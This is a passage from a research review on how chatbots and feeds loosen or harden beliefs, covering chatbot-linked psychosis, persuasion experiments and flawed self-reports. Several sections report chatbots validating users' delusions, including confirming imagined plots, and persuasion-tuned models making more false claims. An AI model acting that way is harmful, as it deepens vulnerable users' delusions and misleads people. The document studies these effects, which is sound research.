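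Previous illness can't explain every case. The Pulitzer Center reports that Jim had never experienced psychosis or mania before his long conversations with Grok. But every psychotic illness has a first episode, so having no earlier episodes doesn't prove that the chatbot was the cause.

### What the case counts leave out

The best-known counts come from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. It had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). By 26 March it had collected stories from 22 countries, including 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests, according to Guardian figures quoted by Irish Tech News. Audience Intelligence's undated account of the BBC investigation reports 414 documented cases.

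These numbers show that the problem exists and can be deadly, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and never contacted the group. A growing total may mean that more people are becoming deluded, or that more have read about the group in the news, as Jim did.

The counts also lack a comparison group. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites a survey in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis also begins most often at those ages, so many young people would have a first episode while using a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect. To estimate how many cases chatbots cause, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

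### What companies and hospitals have measured

Companies can instead start with all conversations and look for the worrying ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's view of reality. In the worst of these, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. They also looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

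| Source | What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 1.5 million conversations | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that this had happened | 1.5 million conversations | 0.048% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a given week | 0.07% |
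| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis got worse with chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |

Claude most often distorted reality by validating what the user already believed, and less often by inventing false information. Users typically sought this validation and built on it. In most of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In some, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a plot against the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

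Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300. But Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. They consider their figure for actual distortion a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never return to mention it. The figure could instead be too high if the AI models misjudged some harmless conversations. Because the researchers saw each conversation separately, they couldn't follow a person over weeks or tell whether a few users accounted for many of the cases.

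The third figure, 0.07%, comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be 560,000 people. That is more than a thousand times the number of cases in the Human Line Project's files, but it isn't an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed, because it includes people who were already ill and some to whom ChatGPT may have responded well. OpenAI also warns of false alarms. If its software wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 healthy users, those mistakes would account for most of the 0.07%.

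In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched patient records from an American medical centre for mentions of AI between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse. Seventeen were having their first psychotic episode, though 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

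Bergson and colleagues' rate is the share of a hospital's patients whose doctors recorded a chatbot's harmful role over more than three years. OpenAI's rate is the share of users who show possible symptoms in a single week, so the two aren't directly comparable, though Bergson and colleagues say they converge. The hospital figure is probably too low, because it depends on a chatbot coming up in an appointment. A Danish study of psychiatric records, which found 38 patients with possible harm from chatbots, had the same problem. "We are only seeing the tip of the iceberg," said Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a co-author of the study, in PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

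The company figures date from late 2025, so newer models may behave differently. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had already cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. But in March 2026, researchers quoted in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* judged that every version of ChatGPT they had tested still mishandled psychotic prompts unacceptably often.

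### A tiny average and a few disasters

A hypothetical example shows how the experiment and the case reports can both be right. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for eight weeks, and each rates the claim "Someone is spying on me" from 0 to 100 before and after. The chatbot confirms every suspicion ten of them have, and their ratings rise by 80 points. The other 9,990 get sensible answers, and their ratings fall by an average of 0.1 points.

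The ten people's ratings rise by a total of 800 points and the others' fall by a total of 999, so the average rating falls by about 0.02 points. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had done nothing, or had made people very slightly less suspicious, even though ten people had become convinced that someone was spying on them. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million users would convince 100,000 people of this.

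Velez and colleagues' treated group would have included only one or two such people, far too few to affect the result. The survey would probably not have detected them anyway, since someone can become convinced of a surveillance plot without changing their view of basic income.

It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and judge most users by the worst cases. Ten terrible stories among 10,000 users don't show whether the other 9,990 became more or less reasonable, and news reports naturally feature the ten.

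A better study would follow a very large number of people and count how many cross some threshold, such as becoming nearly certain of a delusion, with a comparison group that uses a different chatbot or none. It would also have to look beyond single replies. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues for judging a chatbot's safety by how conversations develop, because the people who come to harm appear to get there gradually, over days or weeks.

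## Which design features make a belief loosen or harden?

Presenting facts changes beliefs more reliably than any other design feature researchers have tested. Facts can loosen or harden a belief, depending on whether they contradict or support it. A chatbot that listens makes people warmer towards their opponents, but it changes their views on the issue no more than a blunt chatbot does. Tailoring arguments to the user adds little to their effect.

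In most experiments on these features, researchers told the chatbot which side to argue, so the results show what makes a chatbot more persuasive. The same features can harden or loosen a belief, depending on whether the chatbot argues for or against the user's view.

### Facts and evidence

A debunking dialogue could work for many reasons. The chatbot is patient, it answers the user's own points, and it may catch people off guard. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of the treatment on 1,297 people to find out why it works. In one version, they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and in another, they asked people to debate it. In others, the chatbot kept its explanations short, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade.

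Nearly all the versions reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even when the chatbot gave facts without trying to persuade. The exception was a chatbot that tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence, which had no detectable effect. But with only about 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Facts also matter in politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values.

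When the researchers told models simply to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the side they argued for. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but this is a correlation because the researchers randomized the strategies rather than the number of claims.

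These effects on political opinions are larger than we would expect from the debunking experiments. People who initially disagreed with the chatbot's side shifted by about 15 points on average, similar to the fall in conspiracy beliefs. But many of the issues were specific policy proposals, on which people may not have had firm views. The shifts also faded more. In the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

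The most persuasive models became less accurate when they concentrated on facts. With that strategy, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A person in a fact-heavy conversation therefore saw about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate ones and about 2 inaccurate ones otherwise.

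The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Perhaps a chatbot that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. This would also explain why the original DebunkBot was so accurate, since a chatbot arguing that the Moon landings happened has plenty of real evidence.

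Training, like instructions, can make a chatbot more persuasive but less accurate. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had the chatbot pick the most promising of at least 12 drafts each time. This made smaller, openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. After OpenAI retrained GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, the model was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

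Chatbots may loosen beliefs more when they give people new information. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes an experiment in which 811 people discussed American support for Ukraine with a chatbot that either argued for a more moderate position or confirmed what they already thought. Polarization ended up about 20 percentage points lower with the moderating version, though some of that gap may have arisen because the confirming version made people more extreme. The moderating version worked particularly well when people learned something new.

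Facts can harden beliefs in the same way, and one-sided facts seem to have done so in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Ten good arguments for a higher minimum wage might move Tom up from 40 towards the midpoint, but they would push Ruth further from it.

### Detail and expressed confidence

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and confidence of AI messages. They had 304 Americans rate claims from 0 to 100, read one AI message about each claim, and rate the claim again. Some claims were factual, such as where the 2016 Olympics took place, and others were opinions. Brief messages contained one fact and one source, while detailed ones contained at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hesitant ("might"), neutral or insistent ("undoubtedly").

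Neutral messages moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for insistent messages and 10.6 for hesitant ones. Detailed messages moved people about 3.7 points further than brief ones. Detail and a neutral tone also made people more likely to switch sides. Insistent messages were no more likely than hesitant ones to make people switch, perhaps because people distrust a chatbot that contradicts them and sounds too sure of itself.

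Moving towards the AI's position could harden a belief as well as loosen it. In 29% of cases, people already agreed with the AI and became surer. In 21% they switched to its side, and in 9% they kept their own view but held it less strongly. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so anyone who became surer because it agreed with them became surer of the truth. On opinions, half of the messages supported the person's view, so a detailed message was as likely to reinforce an opinion as to challenge it.

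People moved away from the AI's position about 23% of the time after a hesitant message, compared with about 18% for the other two tones. This is a problem if a chatbot hedges about something well established. But Wu and colleagues changed the tone without changing the evidence, so their results don't show that a chatbot should sound neutral when the evidence is weak. Someone who becomes less certain after reading "might" may be responding sensibly.

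The experiment used single messages rather than conversations, and 94% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI. More sceptical people might react differently to an insistent tone.

### Who seems to be talking

People might listen to a chatbot because they see it as impartial, or dismiss it because it is a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue against beliefs held by 955 people. They told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, and they varied whether the chatbot wrote like a human.

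Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Confidence fell by an average of 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience. The experiment can compare the labels, but it can't measure how much confidence would have fallen without a debunking dialogue, because everyone had one.

The word "expert" only implied that the partner was human, and not everyone believed it. Among participants told their partner was an expert, 45% later described it in a way that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI. The result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who suspected an AI.

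A newer experiment found that the label does matter. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) studied 554 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Compared with an unrelated chat, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers had expected the AI to do better, because people would feel less judged.

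One weakness of that comparison is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. The excluded people may have been the most sceptical, and the researchers had no reason to exclude similar people from the AI group. Still, the difference would disappear only if those 87 had become about 5 points surer of their theories, which would be surprising after a debunking dialogue.

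Both results could be right. People may be warier of AI when their health is at stake, and attitudes towards AI may have worsened between the two experiments, as Ballot and colleagues suggest. In either case, debunking doesn't depend on people thinking a machine is more objective than a person.

Believing that the chatbot is on the other side politically has a clearer effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on some question, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, some participants read that its developers had trained it on data skewed towards the opposing party's sources. In the strongest version, they also saw a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

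Without a warning about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without the warning and 22% did so with it. Warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. Warnings that named the opposing party weakened the effect more than one that mentioned bias in general.

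This resistance is sometimes reasonable, because people should discount what a chatbot tells them if it favours one party. But DiGiuseppe and Robison changed only what people had heard about ChatGPT, not what it argued. Politicians who accuse chatbots of bias could therefore make false beliefs harder to correct, even when the chatbots are accurate.

### Manner

A chatbot can bluntly tell a user that they are wrong, or it can acknowledge their point, ask what led them to it and then disagree. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, compared these approaches in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants discussed whichever of four issues they held the most extreme view on (gun regulation, the war in Ukraine, energy or the budget deficit), while a control group chatted about firefighters.

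Both chatbots made people's positions less extreme than the control chat did, by 0.28 SD for the blunt one and 0.27 SD for the one that listened. On Ruth's 100-point scale, that is about 3 points. The result depends on combining the two experiments, because the first alone showed no significant difference in extremity between the groups.

The listening chatbot made people feel warmer towards a person who disagreed with them on the issue. Their feeling-thermometer ratings of that person rose by 0.23 SD relative to the control group. The gap between the listening chatbot and the blunt one was 0.55 SD, so the blunt one seems to have made people colder towards their opponents, even though it moderated their positions about as much as the listening one did. A researcher would have to measure both extremity and warmth to see both effects.

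People who had talked to the listening chatbot were also more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them, and much more willing to use the same chatbot again. The second result could matter a great deal outside an experiment, where a chatbot can't challenge people who have stopped using it. Hruschka and Appel measured everything right after the conversation, though, so these effects may not have lasted. They also can't tell how much came from acknowledging people's views and how much from asking questions.

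### The user's own effort

Psychologists have long argued that people find their own arguments more convincing than other people's. A chatbot might therefore do better to help Ruth build the case against her view than to present it to her. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (2026), Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues tested this with 527 Americans. Some argued for their own view while a chatbot supplied the counterarguments, and others had to come up with arguments against their own view.

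The researchers expected the devil's advocates to become less polarized, but the people who argued for their own view depolarized more. They moved 0.20 SD further towards the opposing position than the devil's advocates did, and the gap between their opinions of people who agreed with them and people who didn't shrank by 0.21 SD more.

People who played devil's advocate may have changed their views less because arguing against yourself is hard and many did it half-heartedly. Another possible explanation is that, in a debate, the chatbot took the side they really agreed with, so they heard more facts in favour of their own view. In that case, the smaller change wouldn't mean that making the opposing arguments yourself doesn't work. Consistent with this second explanation, devil's advocates changed more when the chatbot treated the exchange as a shared discussion instead of a contest.

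Zhu and colleagues also had 58 people write an essay without a chatbot. Among people defending their own view, those who used a chatbot moved 0.43 SD further towards the other side than those who wrote an essay. Devil's advocates moved no further with a chatbot than with an essay. These comparisons are rough because so few people wrote essays. Two weeks later, the devil's advocates who had used a chatbot described themselves as slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives than before, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

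Spelling out the arguments for a belief may be enough to loosen it. In two experiments with 5,000 participants, *Beyond argumentation* tested a chatbot that asked people to do this on issues such as abortion and gun regulation. People with extreme positions became more moderate than those whose chatbot only corrected their grammar. They also donated more across party lines, which is stronger evidence than a rating because it cost them something. The effect was mostly among people who were less confident to begin with, and only some of it lasted a month.

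This complicates the finding that persuasion fails without facts. Someone who thinks the Moon landings were fake may be missing an explanation of the shadows in the photographs, which reflection won't supply. But someone with an extreme view on abortion may already have heard the main facts, so thinking about how others see the issue could loosen that view more than another statistic would. *Beyond argumentation* supports this reading, because people considered other perspectives more even though their arguments did not improve.

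### Conversation, personalization and memory

A conversation persuades people more than a fixed text does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. The back-and-forth may not account for the whole difference, because a nine-minute conversation also has room for many more facts.

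Personalizing a chatbot's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive, despite a common worry that a chatbot that knows a lot about its users could find the perfect argument for each of them. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average, this made the models 0.43 points more persuasive, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Telling models to use facts added 2.3 points.

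Earlier evidence suggested that personalization had a larger effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of research on the subject, describes a study in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in debates, but clearly more persuasive when it had some personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested far more people and compared models with and without such information. A chatbot may still gain from responding to the individual, since even without personal information about Ruth, it can read her messages and answer the objections she raises.

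Personalization could matter more when nobody has told the chatbot which side to take. A chatbot told to persuade can use a user's politics only to argue a little better, but a default chatbot that remembers them might also change which facts it gives. The Princeton audit found a slight shift of this kind in ChatGPT's answers, though it did not measure whether users' beliefs changed. If memory makes a chatbot choose more facts that suit the user, those facts, which are its most persuasive feature, will tend to harden the user's beliefs.

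### The matching features of a feed

A feed's designers choose what its ranking system optimizes for and which sources it draws on. In the experiments described earlier, moving hostile posts down the feed on X made users feel slightly warmer towards the other party, while cutting like-minded sources on Facebook had no detectable effect.

A newer feature is the AI summary, which puts generated text next to people's posts. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in simulated social media environments. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without consistently making them more toxic or negative. But people engaged less with the conversations, and their comments came to resemble the summaries. A platform that ranks posts by engagement may therefore have little reason to add summaries.

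People can write more similar comments without holding more similar beliefs. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions directly, in an experiment where 144 people read simulated discussions. Seeing the percentage of commenters who agreed or disagreed pulled some readers towards the majority view more than reading the comments alone did. Others saw a written summary of the discussion, which made polarized threads seem more balanced than they were, and these readers changed their opinions less.

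The percentages could move people's views closer together or further apart. If Ruth and Tom both read a thread in which 80% of commenters support a higher minimum wage, both will feel pressure to support it more. If Ruth's feed shows her that thread and Tom's shows him one in which 80% are opposed, the percentages will push their views further apart. The written summaries seem to have left people closer to where they started, neither loosening nor hardening their beliefs. With only 144 participants, both findings need repeating.

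Summaries can also be one-sided. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on four public debates, in which people saw search results with or without a summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Their attitudes, policy support and stated intentions ended up closer to the summary's position. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than those in the middle. A summary in a feed might work similarly, but people come to a search page with a question and may be readier to accept an answer.

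The table rates the evidence by how well experiments isolated each feature, how many people they involved and whether the results agree.

| Feature | Direction of the effect | Strength of evidence | Feed, chatbot or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | Towards the side they support, so they can loosen or harden | Strong | Both |
| More detail | Slightly further towards the side it supports | Moderate, from single messages | Both |
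| Confident tone | A neutral tone moves people most and a hesitant one least | Moderate, from single messages | Both |
| Human or AI label | Unclear, since debunking works with either | Mixed | Both |
| Reputation for favouring the other party | Weakens correction by about a quarter | Moderate, from one large experiment | Both |
| Listening manner | Warmer feelings towards opponents, with no extra effect on positions | Moderate, measured immediately | Chatbot |
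| Arguing against one's own view | Loosens less than hearing counterarguments | Weak, because the chatbot's side changed too | Chatbot |
| Spelling out supporting arguments | Moderates some extreme positions | Moderate, with mixed persistence | Chatbot |
| Tailored arguments | Very slightly more persuasive | Strong | Both |
| Memory of the user's politics | Answers lean slightly towards the user's party, with unknown effects on beliefs | Weak, from one preliminary audit | Both, since feeds use past behaviour |
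| Ranking hostile posts lower | Slightly warmer feelings towards the other party | Moderate, from one short experiment | Feed |
| Fewer like-minded sources | No detectable change over three months | Strong for the average user | Feed |
| AI summaries | Towards the summary's position or the majority it reports | Weak for feeds, moderate for search | Feed |

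## Do people's reports match their measured beliefs and behaviour?

People's reports often don't match their measured beliefs and behaviour. People remember their earlier beliefs poorly, and when a survey asks how a belief has changed, many describe how they feel now instead. Measured changes in opinion also don't reliably predict what people do. In one large experiment, chatbots got many more people to sign petitions, but one of the best strategies for changing opinions was the worst for collecting signatures.

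This matters because the claim that AI reinforces beliefs more strongly than social media rests on people's own accounts of how they changed.

### The survey behind the claim

The Global Dialogues are online surveys about AI, each with about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries. The claim comes from the seventh round, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* describes. It reports how AI and social media affected people's certainty about their important beliefs, according to the people themselves:

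| | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| Less certain | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| Any other answer | 50.7% | 47.6% |

The biggest difference is that nearly three times as many people said social media made them less certain as said the same of AI. The share who said AI made them more certain was only 6 percentage points higher than the share who said so of social media. The first two rows combined show that slightly more people reported a change from social media (52.4%) than from AI (49.3%), but the changes from social media were more mixed in direction.

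In its summary of the year's surveys, the Collective Intelligence Project said that AI was reinforcing beliefs "more powerfully than social media". It gave both figures for AI but left out the 38.5% for social media, so readers could easily imagine a much wider gap. The figures also don't support "more powerfully", because they show how many people felt surer, not how much surer they felt. If AI made many people slightly surer and social media made fewer people much surer, AI would have the higher percentage in this table despite having the weaker effect.

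The round had two parts, with 1,033 and 1,055 participants, and the organization calls the combined sample "semi-representative". *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) measures how closely the Global Dialogues match the world's population. It counts 1,022 people from 65 countries in the seventh round, apparently one of the two parts. The balance of men and women was almost perfect, but matching the world's mix of countries, ages and genders would have meant replacing about two-thirds of the participants with people from other groups. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would be about one-fifth off.

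Researchers can correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups, but then a few people's answers count for a lot. Hadfield calculates that the weighted sample would be about as precise as a random sample of 188 people, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points on the 44.5% figure. The comparison between AI and social media would be more precise if the same people answered both questions, but a 6-point gap is still weak evidence about the world's population. The gap in reported doubt is harder to attribute to chance.

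*How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* attributes the result to sycophancy. It cites the finding that people more prone to delusional thinking were also more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37). This shows who seeks validation, but it doesn't explain why users in general felt surer. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* goes further and says that people become more certain the more they talk to AI. Showing that would require at least a comparison of heavy and light users, which the figures it cites don't provide.

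The survey therefore supports the narrower claim that more people credit AI than social media with making them surer. It doesn't establish whether they are right.

### Why people misjudge their own changes

Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people often answer questions about how an attitude has changed by reporting the attitude itself. They call this response substitution. For example, a survey might ask Ruth whether AI has made her more or less certain about the minimum wage. She has never kept track of how certain she was, but she feels certain now, so she answers "more certain".

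Graham and Coppock recommend asking two questions instead of asking directly about change. Ruth would say how certain she is, then how certain she would be if she had never used a chatbot. The researchers would subtract one answer from the other. She still has to guess the second answer, but she can't answer the wrong question by accident. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects four mistakes in the article but upholds its main argument, that asking directly gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often than the two-question method.

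The wording of the question can also greatly affect how many people report a change. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compared the methods. When asked directly, 39% of people said they had become more concerned about COVID after a new variant appeared, and 16% said they had become less concerned. With the two-question method, the shares were 17% and 8%. SurveyMonkey considers the smaller numbers more accurate, and they may be, but not simply because they are smaller.

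The Global Dialogues figures appear to come from a direct question, since they are shares of people who said that AI "makes them more certain". If the two-question method reduced the figures for AI and social media by the same proportion as in the COVID test, they would fall to about 19% and 17%. We can't assume the same reduction would apply here, but the headline figures could depend this much on wording.

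If people are substituting how certain they feel now, they should give the same answer about AI and social media, so this doesn't explain why AI scored higher. But they might also be substituting their opinion of the source. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 55% of people trust AI chatbots, whereas in a Reuters Institute survey, 69% said platforms had made it easier to spread misinformation. Someone who trusts chatbots and distrusts feeds may attribute their certainty to chatbots and their doubts to feeds, which could produce the pattern in the table even if both had the same effect.

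People can also misreport how their beliefs changed because they misremember what they used to believe. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) had students read a text that either supported or contradicted their beliefs, then report their current belief and recall their original one. Those who read a contradictory text were more likely to change their minds, and the students' memories of their original beliefs were biased towards their current ones. The study surveyed 300 students, according to Grand Valley State University's *Do you remember changing your mind*.

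Suppose a debunking chatbot lowers Ruth's confidence that the Moon landings were fake from 80 to 63. If she later remembers starting at 65, she will say the conversation hardly affected her, though ratings recorded before and after it would show a 17-point fall. A survey that relies on memory could therefore miss much of the drop in confidence that the debunking experiments measured.

Direct questions tend to exaggerate change, while poor memory hides it, and we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. They may also affect reports about AI and social media differently. A humiliating argument on Facebook is probably easier to remember than a polite paragraph from a chatbot, so people may recall more of the doubts that social media gave them.

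### Feeling surer for good reasons

People also use chatbots and social media feeds for different things. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 24% of people used AI to get information in a typical week and 7% used it for social interaction. Someone who asks a question and gets an answer will usually feel surer afterwards, while a feed mostly shows people things they didn't ask about, including opinions they dislike. People may therefore report feeling surer after using a chatbot than after using a feed, even if the chatbot hasn't hardened their beliefs more.

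The people in the Global Dialogues may use AI more personally than most. In the year's surveys, 43% said they used it for emotional support every week. This isn't directly comparable with the Reuters Institute's 7%, which came from asking different people a different question, but such a large difference is a reason to be cautious about treating these participants as typical users.

Some of the added certainty may come from learning something true, since in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment chatbots taught people about as much about politics as a search engine did. The doubts that social media causes also aren't always healthy. If a false post makes someone less sure that vaccines are safe, that adds to the 13.9% and makes social media look better in the table.

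Asking people whether they learned anything wouldn't show whether what they were told was accurate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) fact-checked conversations in which chatbots and people argued for political positions. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

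The survey is probably right about the direction of AI's effect. Conlon and Schwardmann measured confidence and found that it rose after people talked to a default chatbot, even though their decisions converged. But the main feed experiments didn't measure certainty, so they can't show whether the survey's 38.5% figure for social media is right.

### From answers to actions

Researchers could study Ruth's support for a higher minimum wage in at least five ways:

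| Measure | What the researchers record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled change | Whether Ruth says AI has changed her view | She may not remember her earlier view |
| Before-and-after ratings | Her position from 0 to 100, twice | She may give the answer she thinks they want |
| Intention | Whether she says she would sign a petition | Saying yes costs her nothing |
| Choice with money at stake | How much of a bonus she gives to a campaign | The sums are usually small |
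| Observed act | Whether she signs a real petition | She may have other reasons for signing or refusing |

The measures further down depend less on what Ruth says about herself, but they don't always measure her belief better. She might sign because a friend runs the campaign, or refuse because she doesn't want more email. Researchers still have to ask her what she believes, but they should watch what she does if they want to predict her behaviour.

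Studies often measure people's intentions but not their behaviour. After the debunking dialogues, for example, people said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but nobody checked whether they did. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars and environmental behaviour, warns that the effects of conversational AI on beliefs, intentions and behaviour aren't interchangeable.

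### Raising real money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could get people to give away money. They recruited 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the most persuasive could win up to £1,000. They competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

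The experiment included 2,888 people. Most chatted by text for about ten minutes with Claude or a canvasser, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave about 21p more (95% confidence interval 17p to 26p). Talking to Claude rather than a canvasser raised the share of people who gave something by 6 percentage points, and donors who had talked to Claude gave about 13p more each than donors who had talked to a canvasser.

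The canvassers had to type each message during the conversation. Many fundraisers would do better face to face, so the result doesn't show that chatbots are better at fundraising in general. The comparison with the control group matters more here because it shows that a short conversation with a chatbot can change what people do with their money.

Giving an extra 21p doesn't show that someone's beliefs changed. Few people think that helping children is wrong, so the donor may only have learned what the money buys. It is also easier to give away part of a bonus you have just received than part of your wages.

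The effect on giving did not seem to last. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the conversation with Claude nor the one with a canvasser had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

### Signing without changing your mind

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and actions in the same people, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign a real petition on a subject such as voting reform, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A control group instead discussed an unrelated topic, such as recycling.

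To sign the petition, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The chatbots raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first, people also donated about 8p more of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. When they had the chance to switch the money they had raised to another charity, they were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with that organization.

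The chatbots also made people more supportive of the petitions, by 0.15 SD in the second experiment. So on average, opinions and actions moved in the same direction, but the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot one of eight strategies. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective for changing opinions, as in the earlier research on persuasion, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a version that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Every strategy significantly increased signing, including some that did not significantly change opinions.

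People's sense of how much they had learned followed the same pattern. In both experiments, the versions people felt they had learned the most from changed opinions the most, but did not lead to more signatures.

The researchers conclude that studies of attitudes may generalize poorly to behaviour. That warning is fair, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instructions and found a correlation of 0.05 between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. With so few combinations, the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.5. The second experiment found a correlation of 0.18, but it compared only eight strategies, and they produced such similar numbers of signatures that there was little variation for the effect on opinions to explain.

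These correlations also compare chatbots rather than people. They show that a chatbot that is better at changing opinions isn't necessarily better at getting signatures, but people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't.

The most useful clue is that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, but the pattern fits a familiar political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters.

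Suppose the petition called for a higher minimum wage. Tom might move from 40 to 45 after hearing some new facts and still not sign, while Ruth might stay at 60 and sign. A survey of attitudes would record a change only in Tom, although Ruth was the one who acted.

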